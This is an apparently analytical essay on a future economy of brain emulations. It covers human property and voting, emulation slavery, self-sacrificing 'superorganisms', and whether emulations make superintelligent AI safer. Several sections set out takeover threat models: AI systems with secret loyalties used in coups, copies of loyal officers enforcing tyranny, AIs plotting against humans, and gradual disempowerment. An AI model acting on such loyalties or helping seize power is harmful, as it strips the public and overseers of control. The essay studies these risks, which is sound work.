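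Living far from the cities would protect humans from some of the fighting, but not from radioactive fallout or the loss of electricity and food deliveries. Revolutions could harm them too. A new government might leave humans alone but still cancel the old government's debts, including bonds whose income humans lived on.

The shared financial system that is supposed to protect humans from theft would also expose them to every crash. A bank run that lasted a subjective month for emulated customers would be over in 44 minutes, before most human customers had heard about it. A human who sued for her money and waited six months for a hearing would need records from 500 subjective years earlier. Humans would be safer with some of their wealth in things they could use directly, such as farmland and local power supplies, even if those assets grew in value more slowly.

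Heat is another danger, because computers turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre, or roughly 1,900 terawatts over the whole Earth. If energy use doubled monthly from today's 18 terawatts and the new energy came from nuclear power, its waste heat would exceed that within seven months. Solar panels would add much less heat, because the ground would absorb part of the sunlight they use anyway. The oceans take decades to warm fully, so most of the warming would come after a one-year era, but people living near the cities could suffer from the heat much sooner.

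### If the workers are not copies of people

Hanson thinks his case for shared law also applies to ordinary AI. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. They would want low prices, people they liked and protection from theft, and wouldn't care much how the inhabitants answered a survey about values. He argues that humans could likewise prosper among far more capable robots if the robots used the same law with humans as with one another. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, which like the first post appeared on Overcoming Bias, he recommends shared institutions for keeping the peace between humans and superintelligence, and playing down the distinction between "them" and "us".

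But ordinary AI would have no human relatives, and perhaps no gratitude or empathy. It might not retire either. Unless the law lets AI models own property, a model that a company replaces with a better one has no savings to protect and nothing to lose if property law collapses. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib, a legal scholar, argues that giving AIs legal rights, including the right to sue people, would reduce the risk that they try to attack humanity. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with others. If they did so in their own interest, they would have some reason to keep those courts working.

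That reason could be weaker for digital minds than for people. The University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) linked the value of law to human limitations. Rules help people work around their limited ability to process information, their biases and the difficulty of coordinating in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. They might also find it much easier to organise a majority against a minority, and the argument from coordination depends on this being difficult. Emulations would keep most human limitations, though copies of the same person might trust one another unusually well.

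Ordinary AI might also make companies less dependent on human customers. Slate Star Codex describes a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and finally its chief executive with software. Software-run banks finance it, and it sells batteries for trucks that carry materials to similar companies. If every company worked like this, humans could disappear without any company losing a customer.

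The coordination argument would then be stronger the more the AIs differed from one another. If many companies built AIs with different aims and gave them property, a plot against humans would still be hard to organise and might frighten AIs that could be next. But if most of the world's workers were copies of one model, a plotter would hardly need to recruit anyone, because any copy in the same situation would probably reach the same decision.

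## Who would hold political authority

Courts can protect human property only if whoever governs allows it. Governments today rely on citizens living at the same speed and on nobody being able to produce new adult citizens quickly. Emulations would change both. If a human legislature took a month to pass a law, a typical emulation would experience about 83 years of politics in the meantime. A ten-minute phone call with a human minister would last about a week for the emulation, and an eight-hour wait while the minister slept on a decision would last eleven months.

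### Votes that can be copied

If every mind had one vote, people could create voters by copying emulations. If an emulation costs $2 an hour to run at human speed and needs five subjective minutes to vote, each vote would cost about 17 cents, whatever speed the emulation runs at. A hundred million extra votes would cost about $17 million. If the copies came from a loyal supporter, nobody would have to persuade them, and they could stop running as soon as they had voted.

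Hanson agrees that one vote per emulation works badly and thinks votes weighted by speed might work. A mind that runs twice as fast would get twice as many votes. Since running it would also cost twice as much, somebody with a fixed budget couldn't gain votes by running many slow copies instead of one fast one.

But if votes are weighted by how fast a mind runs, anyone who rents twice as much computing power gets twice the votes, and employers who pay for their workers' hardware decide how many votes those workers have. Officials would also have to know how fast every mind had been running, or people would speed up just before an election. Hanson accepts that this requires intrusive monitoring.

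Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that, under ordinary democratic principles, digital minds would be entitled to political control if they greatly outnumbered humans, including control over welfare payments and property law. A commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the strong claims of exceptional individuals with the combined claims of a large group. That may be a fair criticism of their definitions, but the argument about voting depends only on numbers, so it holds even if no digital mind matters more than a human.

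Shulman and Bostrom judge possible limits by asking what we would accept for humans with the same abilities as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict reproduction. Parents might have to post a bond that covered the child's needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most clones. For example, a person who made 99 copies of herself might have to share her vote with them, so that each of the hundred had a hundredth of a vote.

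The three voting rules give very different results. The table assumes that there are eight billion humans, and that the emulations are copies of 1,000 people and run at 1,000 times human speed.

| Voting rule | Human share of votes with a billion emulations | Human share with a trillion emulations |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 89% | 0.8% |
| Votes weighted by speed | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| Copies share the original's vote | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

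Going from a billion emulations to a trillion takes ten doublings. If the number doubled every month and each mind had one vote, humans would go from a large majority to a minority in less than a year, probably between two elections.

If all copies of a person shared one vote, humans would formally stay in control however many emulations there were. But a trillion emulated workers with 1,000 votes between them would have little reason to respect election results, especially once copies of the same person disagreed about politics.

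Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They ask whether a special privilege for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They still think a compromise in which humans keep their property and some privileges could be defensible, much as societies protect minorities who are expensive to support. To make the compromise last, people could create a large majority of contented digital minds who wanted to uphold it. That raises the question of whether it is wrong to design minds so that they will consent. For emulations, much of that design would be choosing whom to copy.

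*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. For instance, illegally created copies might have less political power than similar minds created legally.

To enforce any such rule, a government must be able to find out what private computers are running. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using digital minds as inspectors. An inspector would examine everything on a machine, report only whether somebody was breaking the law, and then lose all memory of the visit. This could protect privacy, but it would give enormous power to whoever chose the inspectors and wrote the law.

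### Rulers who run faster

Hanson expects emulated leaders to run faster than the people they govern. He thinks emulations' speeds would cluster at levels, each about eight times faster than the one below, and that faster emulations would have higher status. A ruler one level above typical emulations would have about eight days to think for each of theirs. She could also fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of herself, solving autocrats' old problem of having to delegate to people they can't fully trust.

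Citizens might worry about what such a ruler was hiding. Hanson's remedy is a sealed computer he calls a safe. The ruler and a citizen each put a copy of themselves inside, and the ruler's copy shows the secret evidence to the citizen's copy. The safe outputs only a yes or no, and then both copies end. The citizen learns whether she would have agreed with the ruler, without learning the secret. The method works only if the evidence is genuine and the computer reports the answer correctly. A copy inside the safe can't check a document against anything outside, and a ruler who controlled the hardware could fake the answer.

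Hanson also proposes letting decision markets advise governments. Suppose a city is considering a new power station. Traders buy and sell two claims on the city's future income. The city cancels all trades in the first claim if it doesn't build the station, and all trades in the second if it does. If the first claim has the higher price, traders expect the station to make the city richer.

Decision markets could run at the speed of their traders' thinking, so humans might choose a goal once and leave the daily decisions to the market. But choosing the goal would then be the main political decision. Hanson thinks competitive cities and clans (a clan is all the copies of one person) might choose profit or long-term influence, and neither goal includes human welfare. Prices could also mislead. If a city tended to build power stations only when it was already doing well, the claim that applies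 if a station is built would have a higher price even if the station was useless.

Even with good institutions, a few large blocs might dominate emulation politics. Hanson expects members of a clan to trust one another more than relatives do today, and he thinks shifting coalitions of clans may control firms and cities, with costly lobbying and policy changes. With 1,000 equal clans, any 501 that voted together could outvote the rest. If votes were weighted by speed, eight billion humans would count for as much as eight million typical emulations. A coalition might want human support at first, but it would soon not need it.

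### Slaves, employees and shareholders

Voting rules matter only if emulations can vote, and Caplan expects most of them to be slaves. He argues on Econlib that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what lives the copies woke up to. He thinks the only selfish reason for not treating workers as slaves is that owners don't know how much each worker can do. With emulations, an owner could find out by making a few dozen copies, threatening them with death, and seeing what they achieved. The owner could then demand the same from every other copy.

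Caplan thinks owners would copy docile people, so they wouldn't even need to use threats. Caplan (2016) adds that free workers get much of their pay because they can credibly threaten to quit, which slaves can't do. He expects humans to treat emulations worse than they treat animals, and more like characters in a video game. His evidence includes episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which sympathy vanishes once somebody turns out to be a machine. A reader objected that fiction is very weak evidence, and mentioned a story in which a man feels terrible guilt for hurting a robot that shrieks.

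In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviews how slave owners behaved. They used pain and close control mainly for simple work such as rowing or picking cotton, where an overseer could see how hard someone was trying. For complex jobs, they usually gave slaves more discretion and some income of their own. Hanson expects most emulation jobs to be complex. Someone who wanted a claim on an emulation's earnings would motivate her better by lending her money and collecting the debt than by owning her. He also found that docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive.

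In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that threats of pain don't motivate these people. He also notes that most people in history were not slaves. This is weaker evidence about emulations because, as he admits, copies of one productive slave could fill every job in which slavery was profitable.

Hanson's other argument is that low wages leave a slave owner little to gain. Suppose an emulation's hardware costs $2 an hour and a free worker earns $2.20. An owner who kept the whole wage would gain 20 cents, and if slavery made the worker even 10% less productive, the owner would lose money. But Hanson expects wages to fall only to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost. If the wage were $8, four times the hardware cost, slavery would still be profitable unless it cut output by at least three-quarters.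 Wages would probably be highest in the first months, so owners would have the most to gain from slavery while legislatures were deciding whether to allow it.

The first people to be scanned might have some protection. Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that early scans would destroy the brain. Either volunteers would have to expect decent treatment, or somebody would have to kill people to scan them. The best candidates would be successful people in mid-career, who could insist on strict contracts. But contracts would offer little protection against a thief who stole a copy of the scan and ran it in secret.

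If Caplan is right, humans would rule as owners. In his review of Hanson's book, he calls humans "ultimately in charge" and says that emulations would dominate them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. He considers this a wonderful future because he thinks emulations wouldn't be conscious. If they are conscious, this society would depend on slavery on an enormous scale.

Even a slave owner would have trouble controlling workers this fast. In a comment on one of Caplan's posts, Peter McCluskey observed that an owner who checked on his workers once a day would leave them alone for about three of their years. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Top managers might run so fast that they did thousands of years of work between inspections. McCluskey expects companies under tight human control to lose to companies that let their managers decide.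 Humans could hire fast overseers, but they would be emulations too, and would have to interpret orders from someone who couldn't answer questions in time.

A docile workforce wouldn't necessarily keep humanity as a whole in charge either, because the people giving it orders could be a handful of owners. By Trammell and Patel's figures, 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. If humans ruled only as shareholders, people without shares would have no say.

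If Hanson is right, emulations would mostly be free and would run their own firms and cities. He accepts that humans could own most of the emulation economy for a while and direct how it spends its spare resources, but they would have to rely on laws that emulations administered. His disagreement with Caplan is partly about words. In 2016 they debated whether robots would eventually "dominate the world", and Caplan (2016) complains that Hanson used a very weak sense of the phrase, in which tractors already dominate farming. Caplan also reports that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson answered that he had meant at most 30%, but even a much lower chance would be hard to reconcile with humans being in charge.

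### Copies that sacrifice themselves

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explains how related emulations might come to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and calls such a group a superorganism.

The members needn't be unusually selfless to accept deletion. A member who thinks of this morning's copy as herself may see deletion as forgetting a day. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. Other members, knowing that another copy would carry on their lives, might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

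A group like this could get more work out of the same hardware. It could save a worker's state when she was rested and at her best, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the most successful ones and delete the rest.

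The political danger is that a government could use the same method to produce loyalty. It would first put a candidate through psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect the software that runs her mind. If she passed, the government would save her mind's state and make as many copies as it needed. The copies would start with identical loyalties, but experience might change them, so the government would delete each one after a short period of work and start a fresh copy from the saved state. Shulman imagines an army, police force and civil service staffed this way, with perhaps one official for every other resident. These officials could enforce a permanent tyranny as well as they could a liberal constitution.

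Superorganisms might also be more willing to start wars. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its rival in a first strike, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own population. Selfish citizens would each face a 90% chance of death. Members of a superorganism would regard the losses as ordinary deletions, and could replace the dead once they had built new hardware. If the population doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months.

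The example understates the damage, because retaliation would probably destroy computers and power stations as well as minds. Until it rebuilt, the winner would have only a tenth of its economy, and a country that had stayed out of the war could conquer it. Superorganisms would therefore still have reason to avoid such wars, unless only two great powers were left or they could attack without much damage. For example, Bostrom and Shulman describe a cyberattack that could replace the enemy's emulations with the attacker's own and leave the hardware intact.

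Shulman argues that competition would spread superorganisms even if most emulations disliked the idea. When wages barely cover hardware, a group with a modest advantage can outbid its rivals for computers until they can no longer afford to run. A country could ban such groups, but if its neighbours allowed them and grew faster, it would have to lift the ban or fall behind. Shulman thinks superorganisms would probably come to make up most of the world's population unless some form of global governance prevented it.

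Superorganisms might eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. One superorganism could conquer the others, or several could agree to share power. Rivals usually can't trust one another to keep an arms treaty, but superorganisms could form joint inspection teams with copies from each side. The teams would search everywhere for violations and then be reset to states saved before the inspection, so that they couldn't take other military secrets home. Bostrom and Shulman warn that such arrangements fail if one side can hide a flaw in the inspectors from the other.

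### Hanson's case for contracts

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that emulations could get most of these benefits from property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before her creation that she would start with certain resources and end when she could no longer pay for her hardware. She would have to accept the deal, but she wouldn't need to share anyone's values. Hanson's own scenario relies heavily on such deals, since copies that end or retire after a day do most of the work in it. He adds that clans would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, and that applying the same rules within a clan would cost little more.

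Keeping the same values across a group of copies would be hard, because people change as they learn their jobs. If one copy specialises in tax law and another in software, there may be no way to merge them into one mind with both sets of skills. The group could keep going back to a single saved version, but it would lose most of what the copies learned. If it lets them develop instead, their values may change along with their skills, so it has to keep testing those values. Hanson doubts that values are a separate part of the mind that stays fixed while everything else adapts.

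He adds that strong loyalty is common in small groups and rare in large ones. A team usually shares more values than a company, and a company more than a nation. Evolution has also long shaped people to be loyal team members, so making them much more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. He concludes that Shulman has shown, at most, that emulation organisations would be somewhat larger than today's.

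Hanson's argument about the economy is stronger than Shulman's. Most of the gains from short-lived workers require only consent to the terms, and a company that erased its employees' experience every day would struggle to compete with one that let them learn. Shulman doesn't show that competition among firms would lead to a single world power.

The argument about armies and police is harder to dismiss. A guard's job changes much less than a lawyer's, so deleting her experience does less harm to her work, and reliable loyalty is worth more. Contracts can't fully replace loyalty here, because these soldiers are the people who would enforce them. Hanson's evidence about large groups also comes from people whom nobody could copy, test thoroughly and restore. A government might have an ordinary market economy and still protect itself with millions of copies of one loyal officer. Shulman establishes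 that a ruler could do this, but not that one ruler would end up governing the world.

### A decisive lead at the start

The first owner of emulations could gain a dangerous amount of power even without a superorganism, especially if emulations arrived abruptly. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman argues that a country that holds back could soon face rivals with economies ten, a hundred or a thousand times as large as its own. He thinks this would push governments to relax their rules, and that a small state such as the United Arab Emirates might move first if it could raise its income a hundredfold.

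The size of a country's lead depends heavily on how fast output doubles. Suppose two countries have equal output and one begins the transition six months before the other. If output doubles every month, the first country's output is 64 times the second's by the time the second begins. If output doubles every year, it is only 41% larger, which might not be enough to risk a war.

A firm would start out much smaller than a large state. One that produced a ten-thousandth of world output would need more than thirteen doublings to match today's world economy. That would take more than a year if its output doubled every month and more than thirteen years if it doubled every year, and in that time the firm's government could regulate it or take it over. A large state could therefore gain a decisive lead through growth alone more easily than a company could.

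Weapons or hacking might give a smaller group power sooner. A month's head start would give emulated engineers a subjective lifetime to design weapons, although building and testing the weapons would still take calendar time. Hacking needs less physical equipment, so the extra thinking time would help hackers more.

A lead in software could also disappear quickly. Bostrom and Shulman note that much of a country's wealth might consist of the skills of its digital minds, which a thief could copy all at once. A rival who stole a trained workforce would still need computers to run it, so the side with more hardware would keep its advantage. The first group would therefore hold power longer if it controlled both the minds and the factories that made their computers.

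People inside a country might use such a workforce to take it over. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and many coups have failed because enough of these people refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

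Loyal emulations could fill the same positions as loyal AI systems. Secret loyalty might be harder to build into them, because nobody knows how to edit a copied brain in detail, but a plotter could copy someone already devoted to him. Bostrom and Shulman recommend putting autonomous police and military forces under the joint control of several groups from the start, so that no one group can use them in a coup. For emulations, this could mean copying officers with different political loyalties and requiring them to agree before using force.

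### When governments no longer need people

Human influence could also fade without a coup or a war. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. The changes could reinforce one another, for example if companies used their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion.

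The argument applies to emulations with little change. A government that collected most of its taxes from emulation firms and relied on emulated soldiers could ignore a general strike by humans, because most humans would no longer have jobs. Caplan's shareholders would have more leverage, but only as long as companies wanted their money and courts enforced their rights.

Humans could keep political power for a while after losing this leverage. Pensioners can't strike, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, though oil now provides a large part of its public revenue. Countries that discovered oil under weak or autocratic governments have often done worse. Institutions can evidently outlast the conditions that produced them, but Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and it has never had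 to deal with a new population that outnumbers its citizens.

Humans might also give up control deliberately. If emulations talked and felt like the people they came from, many voters would think it wrong to deny them rights. Once emulations had equal votes and could multiply, they could win elections without breaking any law. Some people would see this as a peaceful extension of democracy, and others as the end of human self-government.

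A shorter doubling time would also give people less warning. If output doubled yearly and the era lasted ten years, voters would have two or three national elections in which to notice that governments were listening to them less. If the era lasted ten months, many countries would hold no election during it, and voters would have to rely on the laws and constitutions already in force to protect their influence.

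Humans could try to keep up by appointing emulated representatives. A representative running at 1,000 times human speed could follow emulation politics as it happened, but if she reported to her voters once a month, she would live among emulations for most of a lifetime between reports. Voters could use Shulman's method themselves and start a fresh copy from her saved state every calendar day, so that each copy served for less than three subjective years. But each new copy would need a briefing on everything that had happened since that state was saved. After a few calendar months, the briefing would cover several centuries of history, written mostly by emulations.

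## What comes after the emulation era

Hanson thinks something would replace the emulation economy within a year or two, but he says little about what. His few guesses suggest an economy of minds that still came from people but worked together in new ways. Bostrom expects the next stage to be superintelligent AI that isn't copied from human brains. He has also described a future in which competition gradually strips minds of everything that doesn't help them compete, including things most of us would want to keep.

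### Two guesses from past eras

Hanson bases his guesses on his observation that each past era produced one innovation in calculating and one in communicating that the next era depended on. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, one of his candidates for such an innovation in the emulation era is a language for expressing something like brain states. Computers would store every emulation's brain state as a file, but one emulation couldn't read another's thoughts, because no two people's brains are wired alike. With a common language, emulations could share thoughts without putting them into words. They could also run part of a thought on extra hardware and get the result back. Copies of the same person would probably manage this first, since their brains would still be nearly identical.

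His other candidate is a better way to pool beliefs, such as a combinatorial prediction market, where people can bet on any combination of events instead of one event at a time. They could bet, for example, that rents will rise if a power station opens and the neighbouring city doesn't build one. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers, so software has to work out how a bet on one combination should change the prices of all the others. The prices would then form a shared, consistent set of beliefs about everything traders bet on.

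The evidence is even weaker than three data points would suggest. Hanson can't date reasoning and language within the two million years of foraging, so they don't show that anything happened in the middle of that era. The industrial era hasn't ended, so nobody knows where its middle is. By his dates, it began 16 to 24 decades ago and the telegraph appeared 18 decades ago, which is near the era's start or even before it. Only the farming era clearly fits, because it lasted 7 to 10 millennia and the first known writing is 5 millennia old and the first known mathematics textbooks 4.

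Only two of the three pairs have been followed by a new era, because emulations don't exist yet. Hanson has also looked for other regularities in the same eras and found, for instance, that ice ages, the rise and fall of empires and the business cycle each had a period of about a third of their era's doubling time. Anyone who compares three eras in enough ways will find some matches by chance.

His candidates are still worth considering because both would relax a limit that emulations inherit from humans. A reader of the post worried that people who shared experiences directly might change in ways their earlier selves wouldn't have wanted, and might eventually lose their individuality. If so, the successors to emulations might be groups of minds with no clear boundaries between them.

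### One dangerous step or two

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that AI is ultimately a more powerful form of machine intelligence than emulation. An AI might absorb all the available computing power into one integrated intellect, while emulations would surpass humans only in speed and number. So even if emulations came first and their arrival did humans no harm, somebody would probably still build superintelligent AI, a step Bostrom calls the second transition. If AI comes first and is safe, emulations may still follow, but a friendly superintelligence could presumably handle them.

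The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the chance that the arrival of emulations causes one, and s the chance that the second transition does. Emulation first is safer only if

(1 − e) × (1 − s) > 1 − a

For example, suppose a is 30% and e is 10%. If the second transition is as dangerous as building AI first would have been, s is also 30% and the total risk is 37%. Building emulations first would reduce the total risk only if it brought s below about 22%.

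*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide, lists several reasons why emulations might make the later arrival of AI safer. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would be less far ahead of those trying to control it. A mind is probably easier to control when it is more like one's own. If emulations were smarter than humans, they would also be better at research on controlling AI. And the group that led in emulation technology might increase its lead, which could let it develop AI without a rival close behind.

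Emulated researchers would also have more time to think, but no more time to run experiments, so they would do far more thinking per experiment than human researchers do. That could make AI safer by giving them a deeper understanding of what they are building. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, worries that large amounts of hardware can substitute for such understanding. But the extra thinking would help only if nobody else launched an AI in the meantime.

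Bostrom is less sure that emulations themselves would be safe. People understand how humans behave but don't know how modified emulations would. A copy might lose human values and still be good enough to sell, since an employer could be satisfied with an emulated programmer who had lost some of her compassion. Even a perfect copy would have human faults. A slower transition would give people more time to respond, but Bostrom sees no clear reason why emulations would produce one. He also thinks a slower transition would make a world of many competing powers more likely, which he regards as bad.

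He concludes that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that it is unclear whether this makes up for having a second one. According to the guide, promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic that humans can solve the control problem (how to make sure a superintelligence does what we want) and is less worried about a second transition or a world with many powers. It also looks better if emulations and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, and if one wants superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late.

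Promoting emulation can improve safety only if it might change whether emulations or AI arrive first. If emulations were certain to arrive first, hurrying them would only bring superintelligence forward and leave less time to prepare. If AI were certain to arrive first, the effort would probably be wasted. Human emulations are probably still decades away and AI already does part of its own research, so changing the order would now require either a large breakthrough in neuroscience or a long delay in AI.

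### The case for emulations first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that the second transition would be the main danger but thinks emulations are best suited to handle it. His central argument is that a highly competent team of emulations might fail to build a safe AI, but biological humans would be even more likely to.

Eth thinks the first step would be fairly safe. To build a safe AI from scratch, programmers would have to specify values such as fairness in a form a machine could use, and nobody knows how to do that. An emulation would already have the values of the person it was copied from. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm, and psychologists and psychiatrists already have ways of detecting antisocial tendencies in humans. He adds that seven billion beings of human intelligence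 already existed and none had taken over the world.

This last point proves little, because none of those seven billion could make a million copies of themselves or think a thousand times faster than everyone else. The argument about values is stronger, but it depends on who is copied. Eth expects the public to favour candidates more ethical than average, especially while the technology is new and people are still debating who should be scanned. He admits that market forces would probably matter more in an economy like the one Hanson describes, where employers copy whoever earns the most.

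Even those workers might handle AI better than we would. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. On weaker evidence, he also expects them to be more law-abiding and better at coordinating. But Eth also notes that fiercer competition could lead firms to treat safeguards as a luxury. Careful workers can't do much good if their employer must launch first to avoid bankruptcy.

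Emulations could also help to train the AI. One proposal is for an AI to learn human values by watching people and getting feedback from them, but people can give only so much feedback. Fast emulations could produce a thousand years' worth in a calendar year, though at a proportionally higher cost. The AI would also learn the emulations' values, which employers might have selected for profit.

### Getting neuromorphic AI by accident

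Researchers trying to emulate brains might instead build a machine that uses some of the principles by which the brain works but doesn't reproduce anybody's brain. Bostrom calls this neuromorphic AI. He thinks emulation research would probably lead to it before producing even a crude emulation with a distorted, partly human mind.

Eth explains the danger with a curve that plots an AI's safety against how closely it resembles a human brain, from a design made entirely from scratch to an exact emulation. As the resemblance increases, the design gets messier and harder to give chosen values, so safety falls. Very close to the human end, the AI starts to inherit compassion and other human values, so safety rises again. In Eth's version, it ends higher than it started, so the curve is shaped like a J. Neuromorphic AI is near the bottom because it is as messy as a brain but doesn't inherit human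 values.

Efforts to promote emulation could therefore backfire. Suppose AI designed from scratch carries a 30% risk, neuromorphic AI carries 50%, and the emulation path carries 23.5% (10% for its first step and 15% for its second). Promoting emulation then lowers the total risk only if the chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead is less than about one in four.

Eth's solution is to support research that helps emulation more than it helps neuromorphic AI. Emulation requires detailed knowledge of cells, whereas neuromorphic AI requires general principles. He favours developing tiny probes that could record activity inside living brain tissue at a scale smaller than a cell, because he thinks emulation is unlikely without them. But he acknowledges that the probes would also help neuroscientists discover general principles, so his solution works only if they help emulation more.

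Some of the spillover may have happened already. In 2014 Bostrom listed what we knew about the brain, including that it is a neural network and learns by reinforcement. Companies have since built their most capable AI systems from artificial neural networks, trained partly by reinforcement learning, without a detailed map of any mammal's brain. Further brain research may therefore add less to the danger than seemed likely in 2014, although it could still supply principles that AI developers lack.

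### If competition never ends

The second transition might leave many AIs competing with one another rather than a single one in control. Bostrom's 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers where such competition could lead. In one scenario, uploaded minds find it cheaper to replace parts of themselves with standard modules that do the same job better. They continue until the economy is full of complex, intelligent machinery but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds that spend time on art, humour and play lose out to minds that only work. Bostrom doubts that evolution has any built-in tendency to preserve what we value.

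How quickly this would happen depends on the kind of competition. Suppose half the world's capital belongs to minds that spend a tenth of their investment income on art, and the other half to minds that reinvest everything. When the second group's capital has doubled ten times, the art lovers' will have doubled nine times, and they will still own a third of the total. After a hundred doublings they would own about a thousandth, but no economy confined to the Earth could double a hundred times. An emulation era of ten doublings would therefore be too short for competition through investment alone to get rid of art.

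Competition for jobs could work much faster. If wages barely cover the rent for hardware, a worker without savings who spends a tenth of her working hours on music can't pay the rent. Hanson expects wages to stay somewhat above that level, and some play probably makes people more productive. Poor understanding of how brains work would also protect emulations, because an employer couldn't easily remove a sense of humour without breaking something else. This protection would weaken after the second transition, when engineers could build minds with only the abilities they wanted.

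Minds that cared about art could also put it off, reinvesting everything and competing as hard as anyone until they were secure. But as long as they had rivals, they would have a reason to keep waiting, and their descendants or later versions might no longer care about art.

Bostrom argues that under such conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the loss, by changing what evolution rewards. It might tax minds that only work and subsidise those that don't. One country couldn't do this for long, because its competitors would outgrow it, so the policy requires a singleton. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) adds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A bad one might be worse than competition, since it would have no rivals to replace it. A singleton of superorganisms, for instance, could preserve only the values of the few people its members came from.

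Hanson also expects evolution to simplify values. His 2021 post *On Evolved Values* predicts that our descendants will eventually know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants. Humans have a jumble of desires that led to children in past environments but can fail to when conditions change, as when people want sex but use contraception. A mind that simply wanted descendants could work out how to have them in any environment. Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. A reader objected that "more descendants" is too simple a goal, because evolution also favours creatures that help relatives who aren't their descendants.

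In a note added to *On Evolved Values*, Hanson allows that there may be stable arrangements in which the minds that reproduce most also happen to promote other values, but he thinks the right conditions might be hard to maintain for long. He and Bostrom therefore disagree more about how far we should go to stop unregulated competition than about what it would do.

Hanson is more willing to let unfamiliar successors inherit the world. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* quotes him as saying that future AIs are "literally our descendants", not competing aliens. In a debate Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he points out that human values on subjects such as gender, family, work and religion have already changed a great deal. He asks whether people who fear AI object to the speed of such changes or expect a different kind of change. His opponent thinks it would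 be bad if most of the future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good.

The blog post *The future of values* supports part of Hanson's case. It argues that even if history continued as it has for thousands of years, our distant descendants' values would seem as strange to us as ours would to our distant ancestors. So we can't compare Bostrom's scenarios with a future in which our values stay as they are.

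But Hanson's comparison with earlier generations would no longer apply if our successors were not conscious. Whenever values changed in the past, there were still people who could enjoy the new way of life. If the successors felt nothing, nobody would enjoy anything, however well they reproduced, and it would matter little that they were our descendants. Hanson's view would be much easier to accept if they were conscious but cared about things we find pointless.

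Hanson has since become more worried about a lack of competition. According to the summary of an interview on The Trajectory, he warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. A singleton that protected our values by suppressing competition might have the same weakness, because it would have no rivals to learn from and could discover a mistake too late to correct it.

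### Choosing before or choosing through others

Humans would have little time to influence any of this once the emulation era began, because emulations could experience centuries of debate about the second transition before a human commission finished its report. Even if there were only a billion typical emulations, humans would do less than 1% of the world's thinking.

Most human influence would therefore come from choices people made earlier. If emulations are thirty years away, humans have thirty years to prepare for an era that might last one year. In an interview with The World Transformed, Hanson said that getting this right would let us avoid disruptive surprises and have a smooth transition that people saw coming.

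Emulations could amend an early law within a calendar day or reinterpret it over several subjective centuries. They would find it harder to undo the choice of whom to scan, because every later copy would start from one of the scanned brains. If a society scanned only its most profitable workers, it couldn't easily add people who cared about other things once copies of those workers had filled the economy. Eth's hopes for ethical emulations depend on this choice, which humans would make at ordinary speed.

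People could also delegate the decision to emulated representatives. But if a representative changed her mind during a long debate, the human she was copied from would have to decide whether she had learned something or her values had merely drifted. That would be hard to check, because the human might need years to read her reasons.

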